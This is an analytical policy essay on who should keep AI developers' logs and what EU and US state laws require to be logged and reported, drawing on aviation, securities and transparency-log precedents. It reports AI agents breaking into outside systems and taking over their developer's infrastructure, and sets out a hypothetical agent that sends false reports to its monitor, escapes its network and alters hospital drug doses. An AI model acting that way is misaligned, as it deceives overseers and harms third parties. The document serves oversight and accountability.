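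AI developers also face less pressure to log than certificate authorities do. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, which makes them nearly useless, but a model works just as well when its developer leaves an evaluation or incident out of the log. Certificate Transparency succeeded largely because a few browser makers could impose it on every authority. A similar rule for AI would need a party whose refusal mattered to developers, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer.

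### SCITT and receipts for other kinds of record

The IETF has extended the idea beyond certificates with Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), which became a proposed standard in June 2026. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) is written for software suppliers, who publish statements such as component lists and security test results, but it is designed to suit other fields too.

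An organisation signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which checks the signature, applies its published rules and adds the statement to a tamper-evident log. The service returns a signed inclusion proof, called a receipt. Anyone who has the statement, the receipt and the service's public key can check them without contacting the service. The standard's example receipt, for a log of eight entries, contains three hashes, like the proof for entry 3 above.

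An AI laboratory could submit a hash in place of a confidential evaluation plan, and register the same statement with several services to avoid depending on one. It could also give every statement about a model the same subject label, so an auditor could collect the plan, the results and the release decision together. Each service has to log its own rules, so an auditor can check which ones applied when it accepted a statement.

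Birkholz and colleagues state that a receipt doesn't prove that a statement is true, or that the organisation registered all of its statements. Entries may also appear in a different order from the one in which the organisation signed them, which is another reason to register each plan before the first run. If someone steals a service's signing key, the standard allows the service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts. To a witness this would look like truncation, so the service would have to explain it publicly.

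The standard requires a log to have a single history but leaves the data structure and its security to other specifications. A laboratory that ran its own transparency service would therefore still need outside witnesses.

Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A regulator could apply this rule to evaluations by ignoring any claim that a model is safe unless the laboratory had registered the plan and every run, which would give the laboratory a reason to log. Incidents are harder because a developer that hides one makes no claim for the regulator to reject. Pressure to log incidents has to come from legal duties, contracts, or the chance that someone else holds a record, as Hugging Face did in July.

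## Choosing who keeps the log

A developer normally holds the only full record of what its models did. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests. In August, while assembling files for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the search had missed, including one of a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incidents as serious.

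The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* notes that almost no other developer could run a search that large, and that the January incident still went unnoticed until August. An outside custodian would have struggled to run the same search. But Anthropic noticed the missing transcripts while preparing to show its files to an outsider, so it may matter who else expects to see a log, as well as who stores it.

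### Holding the full log or only its heads

A party with the full log can read, search, disclose, lose or leak it. A witness holds only the log heads, so it has no entries to read or disclose. If a developer destroyed its log, the witness could prove that the log had contained 4,812 entries but could not say what was in them.

A witness has much less to store and protect than a custodian. A signed head is about 100 bytes, so a witness that stored one every hour would have less than a megabyte after a year, while the custodian of a full log might receive the 96 gigabytes a day estimated earlier. Someone who stole the heads would learn how fast the log was growing but nothing about its contents.

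A sealed copy is a compromise in which an outsider stores the log in encrypted form and someone else holds the key. The developer then cannot destroy the evidence, but if it has the only key, it can refuse to open the copy. The parties can avoid this by splitting the key among, for example, five holders, so that any three can open the copy together. An investigation could then proceed even if two holders lost their shares or refused to cooperate.

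### The possible custodians

| Custodian | Access to events | Incentives | Security burden | If it fails or is captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete and immediate | Wants to find faults, but may want to hide them too | Little beyond what it already carries | The only full record may disappear |
| Paid auditor | Whatever its contract allows | Wants the next contract | Heavy, especially if it serves several rivals | It may overlook gaps to keep a client |
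| Non-profit evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to | Needs a name for honesty, but also needs continued access | Heavy for a small organisation | A leak could end its access everywhere, and few others could replace it |
| Regulator or state institute | Whatever the law or an agreement gives it | Public duty, subject to political pressure | Heavy, since foreign spies would want the logs | Outsiders can't easily replace it |
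| Industry body | Whatever its members agree to send | Protects the industry's reputation | Heavy, since one breach could expose every member | Standards fall for all members at once |
| Several parties jointly | Whatever the developer sends to each | Different for each party, so collusion is harder | Light for heads, heavy for several full copies | The others can carry on if enough remain |

Unless an outside custodian runs its own recorder, it receives only what the developer's recorder sends.

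The Enron case shows how a paid auditor can go wrong. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron, an energy company, and $27 million for other work for the company. In autumn 2001, as Enron came under investigation, Andersen staff shredded Enron papers. The US Supreme Court later overturned the firm's conviction because of faulty jury instructions.

AI developers have begun to form similar ties. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (an outsider who works inside the company) and will pay it directly for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

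A non-profit may have fewer conflicts of interest but also less money for security. METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March, someone stole a key from a researcher's badly protected machine and used about $600,000 worth of model credits over three weeks. METR suspects that the thief found the machine by searching lists of new websites, such as those in Certificate Transparency logs. In May, while attackers were probing METR's systems, a bug in its public transcript viewer could have exposed some confidential model outputs. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR believes that no attacker used it. METR has since hired a security lead and expanded its own logging. A custodian of several developers' full logs would attract much more determined attackers.

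State institutes have often depended on the developer's consent too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary. With its access, CAISI found two unknown weaknesses in an OpenAI agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. Haven's *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (2024) questioned whether CAISI's predecessor could keep people with such skills, since leading researchers could earn nearly $1 million a year at private companies. Institutes can also have incidents of their own when they test models. The UK institute reported one while testing Claude Mythos 5, and it should not be the only keeper of the record of that test.

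An industry body would know the technology and could spread the cost. But *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry-led audits lack credibility and undermine other efforts. Such a body seems more useful as one of several witnesses than as the only keeper of the log.

### Flight recorders

US airlines carry flight recorders at their own expense but lose control of them after an accident. Federal rules require the airline to preserve them until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody. The President appoints the board's members with the Senate's consent, and Congress funds it. The board can issue subpoenas. The airline and the manufacturer may contribute technical experts to the investigation, but not lawyers or insurers.

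Congress also restricted what the NTSB can disclose. The agency may not publish cockpit audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident. Someone suing the airline can obtain other parts only if a judge examines them in private and decides that a fair trial requires them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, may not use the voice recording to fine pilots or take away their licences. Pilots therefore have less reason to fear that a recorder installed to explain crashes will be used to discipline them.

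Records can be lost before they are handed over. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the aircraft landed safely. Its voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of audio, and nobody cut the power in time to stop it from recording over the sounds of the accident. AI transcripts can be lost in a similar way when a container resets, so the developer's systems should automatically send a copy outside the company, without waiting for someone to declare an incident.

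Aviation also has the advantage over AI that an airline can hardly hide a crash. Reuters reported in *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI disclosed this only after the news agency had made it public. If custody of the log transfers only when a developer reports an incident, the developer can keep the log by not reporting.

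### Broker-dealer records under SEC Rule 17a-4

Broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients and themselves, keep their own records under rules set by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep most records for three or six years. From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use write-once storage.

In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative that lets a firm use ordinary storage if its system keeps a complete, time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The trail must include who made each change, where that applies, and enough information to recreate the original. The rule doesn't require hash chains or outside witnesses, so a firm that controlled the whole system could in principle falsify both the record and the trail. The SEC relies on inspections and penalties to discourage this.

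The rule also requires someone to promise in writing that regulators will get the records. Until 2022, a firm with electronic records needed an outside party that had access to them and would hand them over if the firm didn't. Firms objected that this access was a security risk, and the SEC now lets a senior executive make the promise instead. The change made the records safer from outsiders, but it also removed a way for regulators to get them without relying on the firm.

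None of this captures a message that never enters the archive. In December 2021 JPMorgan's broker-dealer agreed to pay the SEC $125 million and admitted that it had not kept business messages its staff sent on personal phones, including through WhatsApp. Dozens of other firms later paid penalties for similar failures. The SEC could at least punish the omission, because the duty to keep the messages existed whether or not the firm had recorded them.

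### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driving aid switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. Within minutes, the Model S sent a file of video and sensor data to Tesla's servers and marked its own copy for deletion.

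When Angulo and Benavides's family sued, Tesla said it didn't have the file. A specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the upload had happened, and Tesla found the file on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding it. Tesla denied this and said it hadn't known it still had the file.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third to blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the finding of liability may change.

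Whatever Tesla knew, the plaintiffs could challenge its account only because traces had survived in the car. AI developers usually run their agents in their own data centres, so an outsider may have nothing comparable to examine. If an outsider had held a hash of the file from the day of the upload, Tesla could not have denied for years that the file had existed, though the plaintiffs would still have needed a court to make Tesla produce it.

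### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same employee-like access. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

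The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

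Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR would receive employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

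The first result under these terms, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November. According to a notice at the top, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

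Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had read only its internal risk report, so there was presumably less to redact. The right to describe redactions is valuable because deeper access gives evaluators better evidence but often means that readers see less of it.

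On 16 November, OpenAI signed its own agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

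Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo can interview. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but objects that none of them includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

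Interviews with staff are a doubtful substitute for records. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them blamed their dismissal on how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that one said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. Even if OpenAI is right, staff may have become more cautious, and an evaluator who can read a complete log depends less on their willingness to talk.

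### METR's inquiry into the Claude incidents

On 9 September, Anthropic announced a separate agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The agreement gives METR transcripts from both within and outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

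These terms are better than those of the July inquiry at OpenAI, which gave investigators six days on site and a fixed list of questions. They are also closer to METR's own proposal for incident investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, and it accepts that tracing the cause to particular training runs could take months. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR's two reviews that autumn covered Anthropic's risk report and the speed of its research, not the incidents.

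METR will also be able to test Anthropic's explanation of the incidents, which has already changed. In July Anthropic said that the models had apparently believed their targets were part of a simulation. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Anthropic published the transcript of the most worrying incident so that others could examine it. They can now dispute Anthropic's interpretation, but they still have to trust Anthropic that the transcript is authentic.

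The embedded evaluator arrangements and the incident inquiry provide access to records but not custody of them. METR's embedded staff work on Anthropic's hardware, and the records stay there when an arrangement ends. A simple improvement would be to let evaluators take the log heads with them. The heads contain no trade secrets and need no redaction. If a later inquiry received a different set of transcripts, METR could use the heads to prove it.

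### Six tests of independence

The table applies six tests of a custodian's or investigator's independence to three of these arrangements.

| Test | US flight recorder after an accident | US broker-dealer's records | METR inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The President, with the Senate's consent | The firm, which keeps its own records | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | The firm | Mainly METR's donors, though developers have given it free model credits |
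| Who can end the arrangement? | Congress | The SEC, by changing its rule | In practice, either side |
| Who sets the scope? | The NTSB | The SEC | METR, within the limits Anthropic agreed to |
| Who can redact? | The NTSB, within limits set by Congress | Nobody, when the SEC asks | Anthropic, in categories defined in advance |
| Who can compel production? | The NTSB, by subpoena | The SEC | Nobody; METR relies on its agreement |

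The broker-dealer fails the first two tests completely, yet its records are still useful evidence because the SEC decides which records it must keep and can demand to see them. METR does better on financial independence, but it has less power over developers than the SEC has over broker-dealers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship between evaluators and developers, and an evaluator that has to ask for access will probably hesitate to offend the company that grants it.

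Who appoints and pays the log's keeper therefore matters most when the keeper interprets the log, because a client can influence the keeper's judgement. If the keeper only stores the log, it matters more what the log covers and whether the company can be compelled to provide records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. In a lawsuit, either side can normally ask the court to order the other to produce documents, but this doesn't help if the company no longer has the transcript.

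### Audit standards boards

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent body that would decide how outsiders audit AI developers. They argue that fixed standards become outdated too quickly, since ChatGPT alone went through several kinds of model within two years. They also want auditors to examine how a company builds and tests its models, because some faults, such as tampered training data, may not show in the finished model. Their precedents include nuclear safety, medicines and accounting, where outside auditors can see a company's internal records without making them public.

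The proposal covers audit standards, not custody of logs, but a board could set common rules for much of what evaluators now negotiate with each company separately. It could require at least two outside witnesses, set minimum retention periods, bar a custodian from doing other business with the developer, and decide which redactions an evaluator must accept.

A board could be captured too, as Manheim and colleagues acknowledge when they warn about regulators in other industries. Its independence would depend much on its funding. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The SEC appoints its members, and companies and broker-dealers pay a compulsory fee, so no company can save money by choosing a more lenient inspector. An AI board funded by voluntary contributions from four or five developers would lack this protection.

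### The case for leaving the log with the developer

Developers have good reasons to keep the full log themselves. Every extra copy is another target, and METR's experience suggests that small organisations find security difficult. A large developer can usually afford better protection against outside thieves, but it also faces a threat from within. OpenAI's agents took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure in July, so a log stored only on the same systems could have fallen under their control. Security is a good reason to limit the number of full copies, but not to keep only one, and it hardly applies to log heads.

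Speed is another reason for the developer to keep the log. During an attack, its staff need to search the log within minutes, without waiting for an outsider's permission. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts also took computing power and models that few custodians have. But the developer can keep a working copy for searches while an outsider keeps a sealed one.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the same facts, such as training methods, may both help a rival and show that a model is dangerous. The risk of helping a rival justifies redacting public reports, and perhaps stopping evaluators from moving straight to a competitor. It is a weaker reason to stop outsiders from holding the evidence in encrypted form. Reviewers can also check whether a claim of secrecy is reasonable. In a 2025 pilot, METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report and concluded that the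 redactions were justified on balance.

The candour argument is that engineers will write less if they expect regulators or opposing lawyers to read the log. They might move awkward discussions to private phones, as the brokers did. Aviation deals with this by restricting how people may use the recording, but the airline still has to give up the recorder. A similar rule for AI could stop employers and regulators from punishing engineers for honest entries about mistakes, while still letting them punish engineers who delete those entries. The protection would have to cover engineers but not the company, because otherwise the company could escape the consequences of an incident by recording it well.

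For now, the best arrangement is probably for the developer to keep the full log and send the log's heads every hour to at least two witnesses that have no other business with the developer. The developer should also give an outsider encrypted copies of dangerous-capability tests and serious incident records, and other parties should together hold enough shares of the key to open them without the developer's consent. A developer could set this up by contract now, but it could also cancel the contract, so a lasting version needs a law that requires the developer to keep sending the copies and gives an investigator the right to open them.

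## What the law requires to be logged, kept and reported

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on advanced AI, but none appears to require a developer to make its logs tamper-evident or to send copies to an outsider. The American laws mainly require developers to report serious incidents and publish summaries of their risk assessments. The EU also requires automatic logs, but only for AI products with sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants.

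The EU AI Act calls those products high-risk systems. It has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The American laws apply to "frontier developers". California defines these as companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and places most of the duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

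| Law | Who must keep what | For how long | Who can demand it | Deadline for incident reports | Tamper-evidence or outside custodian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers: automatic logs | At least six months | National authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Neither |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | Developers: evaluations, main risk decisions, serious incidents | Under the Code, ten years after release for evaluations and five years for incidents | The European Commission | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | Neither |
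| California SB 53 | Developers: unredacted versions of documents they publish | Five years | No specific power | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Neither |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in California | Presumably as in California | No specific power known, but a new state office can make rules | 72 hours | Neither so far |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much as in California, plus a yearly audit report | Life of the model plus five years for the audit report | The state can obtain the audit report | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Neither, but outside auditors check compliance from 2028 |
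| California AB 1405 | Registered auditors: the evidence for their findings | At least ten years | A state agency investigating the auditor | None | The auditor keeps its own evidence |
| California SB 813 | Designated verifiers: unredacted versions of their reports | Five years | No specific power | None | Neither |
| White House accord | No legal duty | – | Nobody | – | No legal duty |

### High-risk systems in the EU

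*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or major changes to the system, and events that the provider and users need to monitor it. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

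Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, to keep these logs for at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers, the organisations that use the system, the same duty. Other laws, including data protection law, can change the period. Each party only has to keep the logs it controls, which may leave gaps when several companies contribute to one product.

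*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) uses an example developed with a bank, a hiring system built on another company's model. The company that builds the hiring system is responsible for meeting the high-risk rules, but it depends on the model's developer for much of the technical information. Punzi and colleagues warn that it may be unable to collect the evidence it needs. For example, the company's log might show that the system ranked an applicant last, while any record of the model's reasoning stayed with the developer.

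National authorities can demand the logs from the provider. Under Article 73, the provider must also report serious incidents to them. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. After an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on preserving evidence, but it doesn't cover the logs.

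Article 15, which covers cybersecurity, requires protection against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how a system behaves. Even if a generous reading extended this to tampering with logs, it would not cover a provider that rewrote its own.

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, the duty to report incidents with high-risk systems presumably has little practical effect.

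### The most capable models in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and track and report serious incidents. It doesn't specify what the records must contain or how long developers must keep them.

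The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this. Developers can choose whether to sign it, and most of the large ones have, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Signatories agree to these deadlines for a first report, counted from when they learn that their model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
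- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it. The reports should describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and include any related patterns the developer has noticed, such as near misses.

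Under the Code, signatories should also keep a record of the main decisions in their risk assessments. Nothing in Article 12 comes as close to the threshold and release entries recommended earlier. But signatories can write the record in any form, and the Code has no provision that would reveal a later change.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a developer for giving incorrect information or refusing access to a model.

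### Frontier developers in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in a public archive of AI laws, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
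- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour

All frontier developers have to report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include a log or a transcript. The clause that sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation mentions only large frontier developers.

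The public can't obtain these reports under California's Public Records Act, because the legislature thought releasing them might endanger public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without names. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company an entry concerns, but they won't be able to confirm it.

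SB 53 contains no general duty to keep logs. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must keep the unredacted version for five years, but this does not preserve test runs the developer left out of the document. Large developers also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and they may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laboratory in the earlier example, which ran five tests and announced only the most reassuring score, might well have broken this rule. But the Attorney General would have to prove it, and SB 53 did not require the laboratory to keep the other four results.

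A large developer can make its logging enforceable under SB 53 by committing to it in its safety framework. The law requires each large developer to publish a framework, and a developer can be fined for not following its own. If a developer committed to sending hourly log heads to two outside witnesses, missing an hour would be a violation. The developer could later remove the commitment, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A regulator that wants better logs could start by asking developers to include such a commitment.

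New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The legislature replaced that text in 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the state's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now identical to California's, which do not require developers to make or keep such records. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* adds that the final law does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers.

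New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They also note that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act. The office might use this power to ask for better records, although a developer could dispute whether the power extends that far.

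Most of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day as New York's law. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that large developers must also summarise, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California has the same requirement. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, reports that some incident reports are exempt from public disclosure, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

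All three states allow a federal rule to replace their own incident-reporting requirements if it is strict enough. So far the federal government has only a voluntary agreement, the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no authority can use it to demand a log.

### What auditors will see and keep

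Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers need one every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act. Since the Act doesn't appear to require a complete log, a developer could presumably pass the audit without one.

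Law firms disagree about who will see the results. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary within 30 days, and send it to the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the developer must publish only a "high-level summary" and give the state the report on request. Under the second reading, a regulator that did not request the report would see only the public summary.

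California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a frontier developer to hire one. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must keep the evidence for its results for at least ten years. So after an audit, some of the evidence will be outside the developer's control. But the auditor can choose what to copy, and the law doesn't require it to store the full log.

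AB 1405 also requires auditors to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they were given. An auditor working under this rule in July would have had to disclose that OpenAI's transcripts lacked times for individual actions. The rule helps only with gaps an auditor can recognise. An auditor who received a selection of transcripts but no list of runs might not realise how many were missing.

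The two states' conflict-of-interest rules also differ. Crowell & Moring says that in Illinois neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. AB 1405 disqualifies an auditor with any financial, business or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence, apart from a reasonable fee for the audit. The bill would therefore be more likely to disqualify an auditor that runs a joint business group with a developer, as Accenture does with Anthropic.

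SB 813 creates state-approved verifiers with proven expertise in AI risk. California must set the application rules and criteria by 2028. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under a standard identified through the new law would be relevant but not conclusive, which gives developers only a weak reason to volunteer. When the state decides how a verifier can lose its approval, it must consider poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Both are sensible tests for anyone who might hold a developer's logs.

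### One incident, five deadlines

Suppose a large Californian developer has signed the EU's Code and is testing an unreleased version of a model that it already sells in Europe and the United States. On the evening of Monday 1 March 2027, during a routine coding test, an agent sends false status reports to the monitoring software and leaves its closed network. The agent breaks into a company whose software sets drug doses for hospitals in Chicago and Lyon, and changes some of the doses.

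At 10:00 on Tuesday, engineers find that the agent made the changes. They warn the hospitals, whose pharmacists correct the doses before anyone is hurt. At 15:00 on Thursday, the developer's safety committee formally decides that this was a critical safety incident, because the agent deceived the monitoring software in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

| Deadline | Recipient | Reason | Logs the recipient could obtain |
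|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 March, 10:00 | A suitable police or public safety authority | Imminent risk of death: 24 hours in California and Illinois | Whatever a warrant or court order covers |
| Friday 5 March, 10:00 | Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours after the facts support a reasonable belief | None automatically; the Attorney General could sue and ask for them |
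| Sunday 7 March | The Commission's AI Office | Five days after the developer learns of its model's part in a cyberattack | Any documents and information the Commission requests, under threat of a fine |
| Sunday 7 March, 15:00 | New York's new office | 72 hours after the developer decides that an incident occurred | None automatically, unless the office makes a rule |
| Wednesday 17 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | None automatically; the Attorney General could sue and ask for them |

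New York's deadline is 72 hours if the final law follows the governor's memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes. Under the memo, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a committee that took three weeks to decide could delay the start by three weeks. Illinois's wording is better because the time starts when the developer has enough facts to identify an incident, whether or not it decides to call it one.

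Even Illinois would need evidence of when the engineers had those facts. If the developer holds the only copy of its log, it could change the recorded discovery date from Tuesday to Wednesday and appear to have reported on time. Hourly log heads held by a witness would expose the change, as long as the engineers logged the discovery when they made it.

The report to California will also arrive long before anyone finishes investigating. If the developer normally deletes transcripts after 30 days, it would delete the agent's transcript on 31 March, two weeks after the California deadline. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit or an official inquiry, and this developer would surely expect one. A developer that decided a similar event was not a critical safety incident might not expect either, and could then lawfully delete the transcript. The retention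 period should therefore be the same whether or not the developer thinks an event is reportable.

Whether European law requires a report depends on which model the agent was running. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's further work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle, so the unreleased version in the example is probably covered. A separate research model that the developer never intended to sell probably would not be covered.

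### Why the rules miss the 2026 incidents

In the July attack, most of OpenAI's agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so OpenAI might have had a duty to report that model's part in the attack.

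Article 12 would not have required logs even if it had been in force. The Act classifies a system as high-risk by its intended purpose, and testing hacking ability is not one of the listed purposes. From December 2027, a bank that uses AI to screen job applicants will have to keep its logs for at least six months, but a laboratory that tests whether a new model can break into protected networks will have no equivalent duty unless the rules for general-purpose models apply.

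For agents that might reach outside systems, the exclusion should depend on how well the developer has isolated them rather than on whether it plans to sell them. OpenAI's agents attacked another company without being released to anyone. There is still a reasonable case for the exclusion, because the AI Act is largely a product-safety law and most products can't hurt the public until someone sells them. Requiring compliance documents for every small experiment would also slow researchers down for little benefit.

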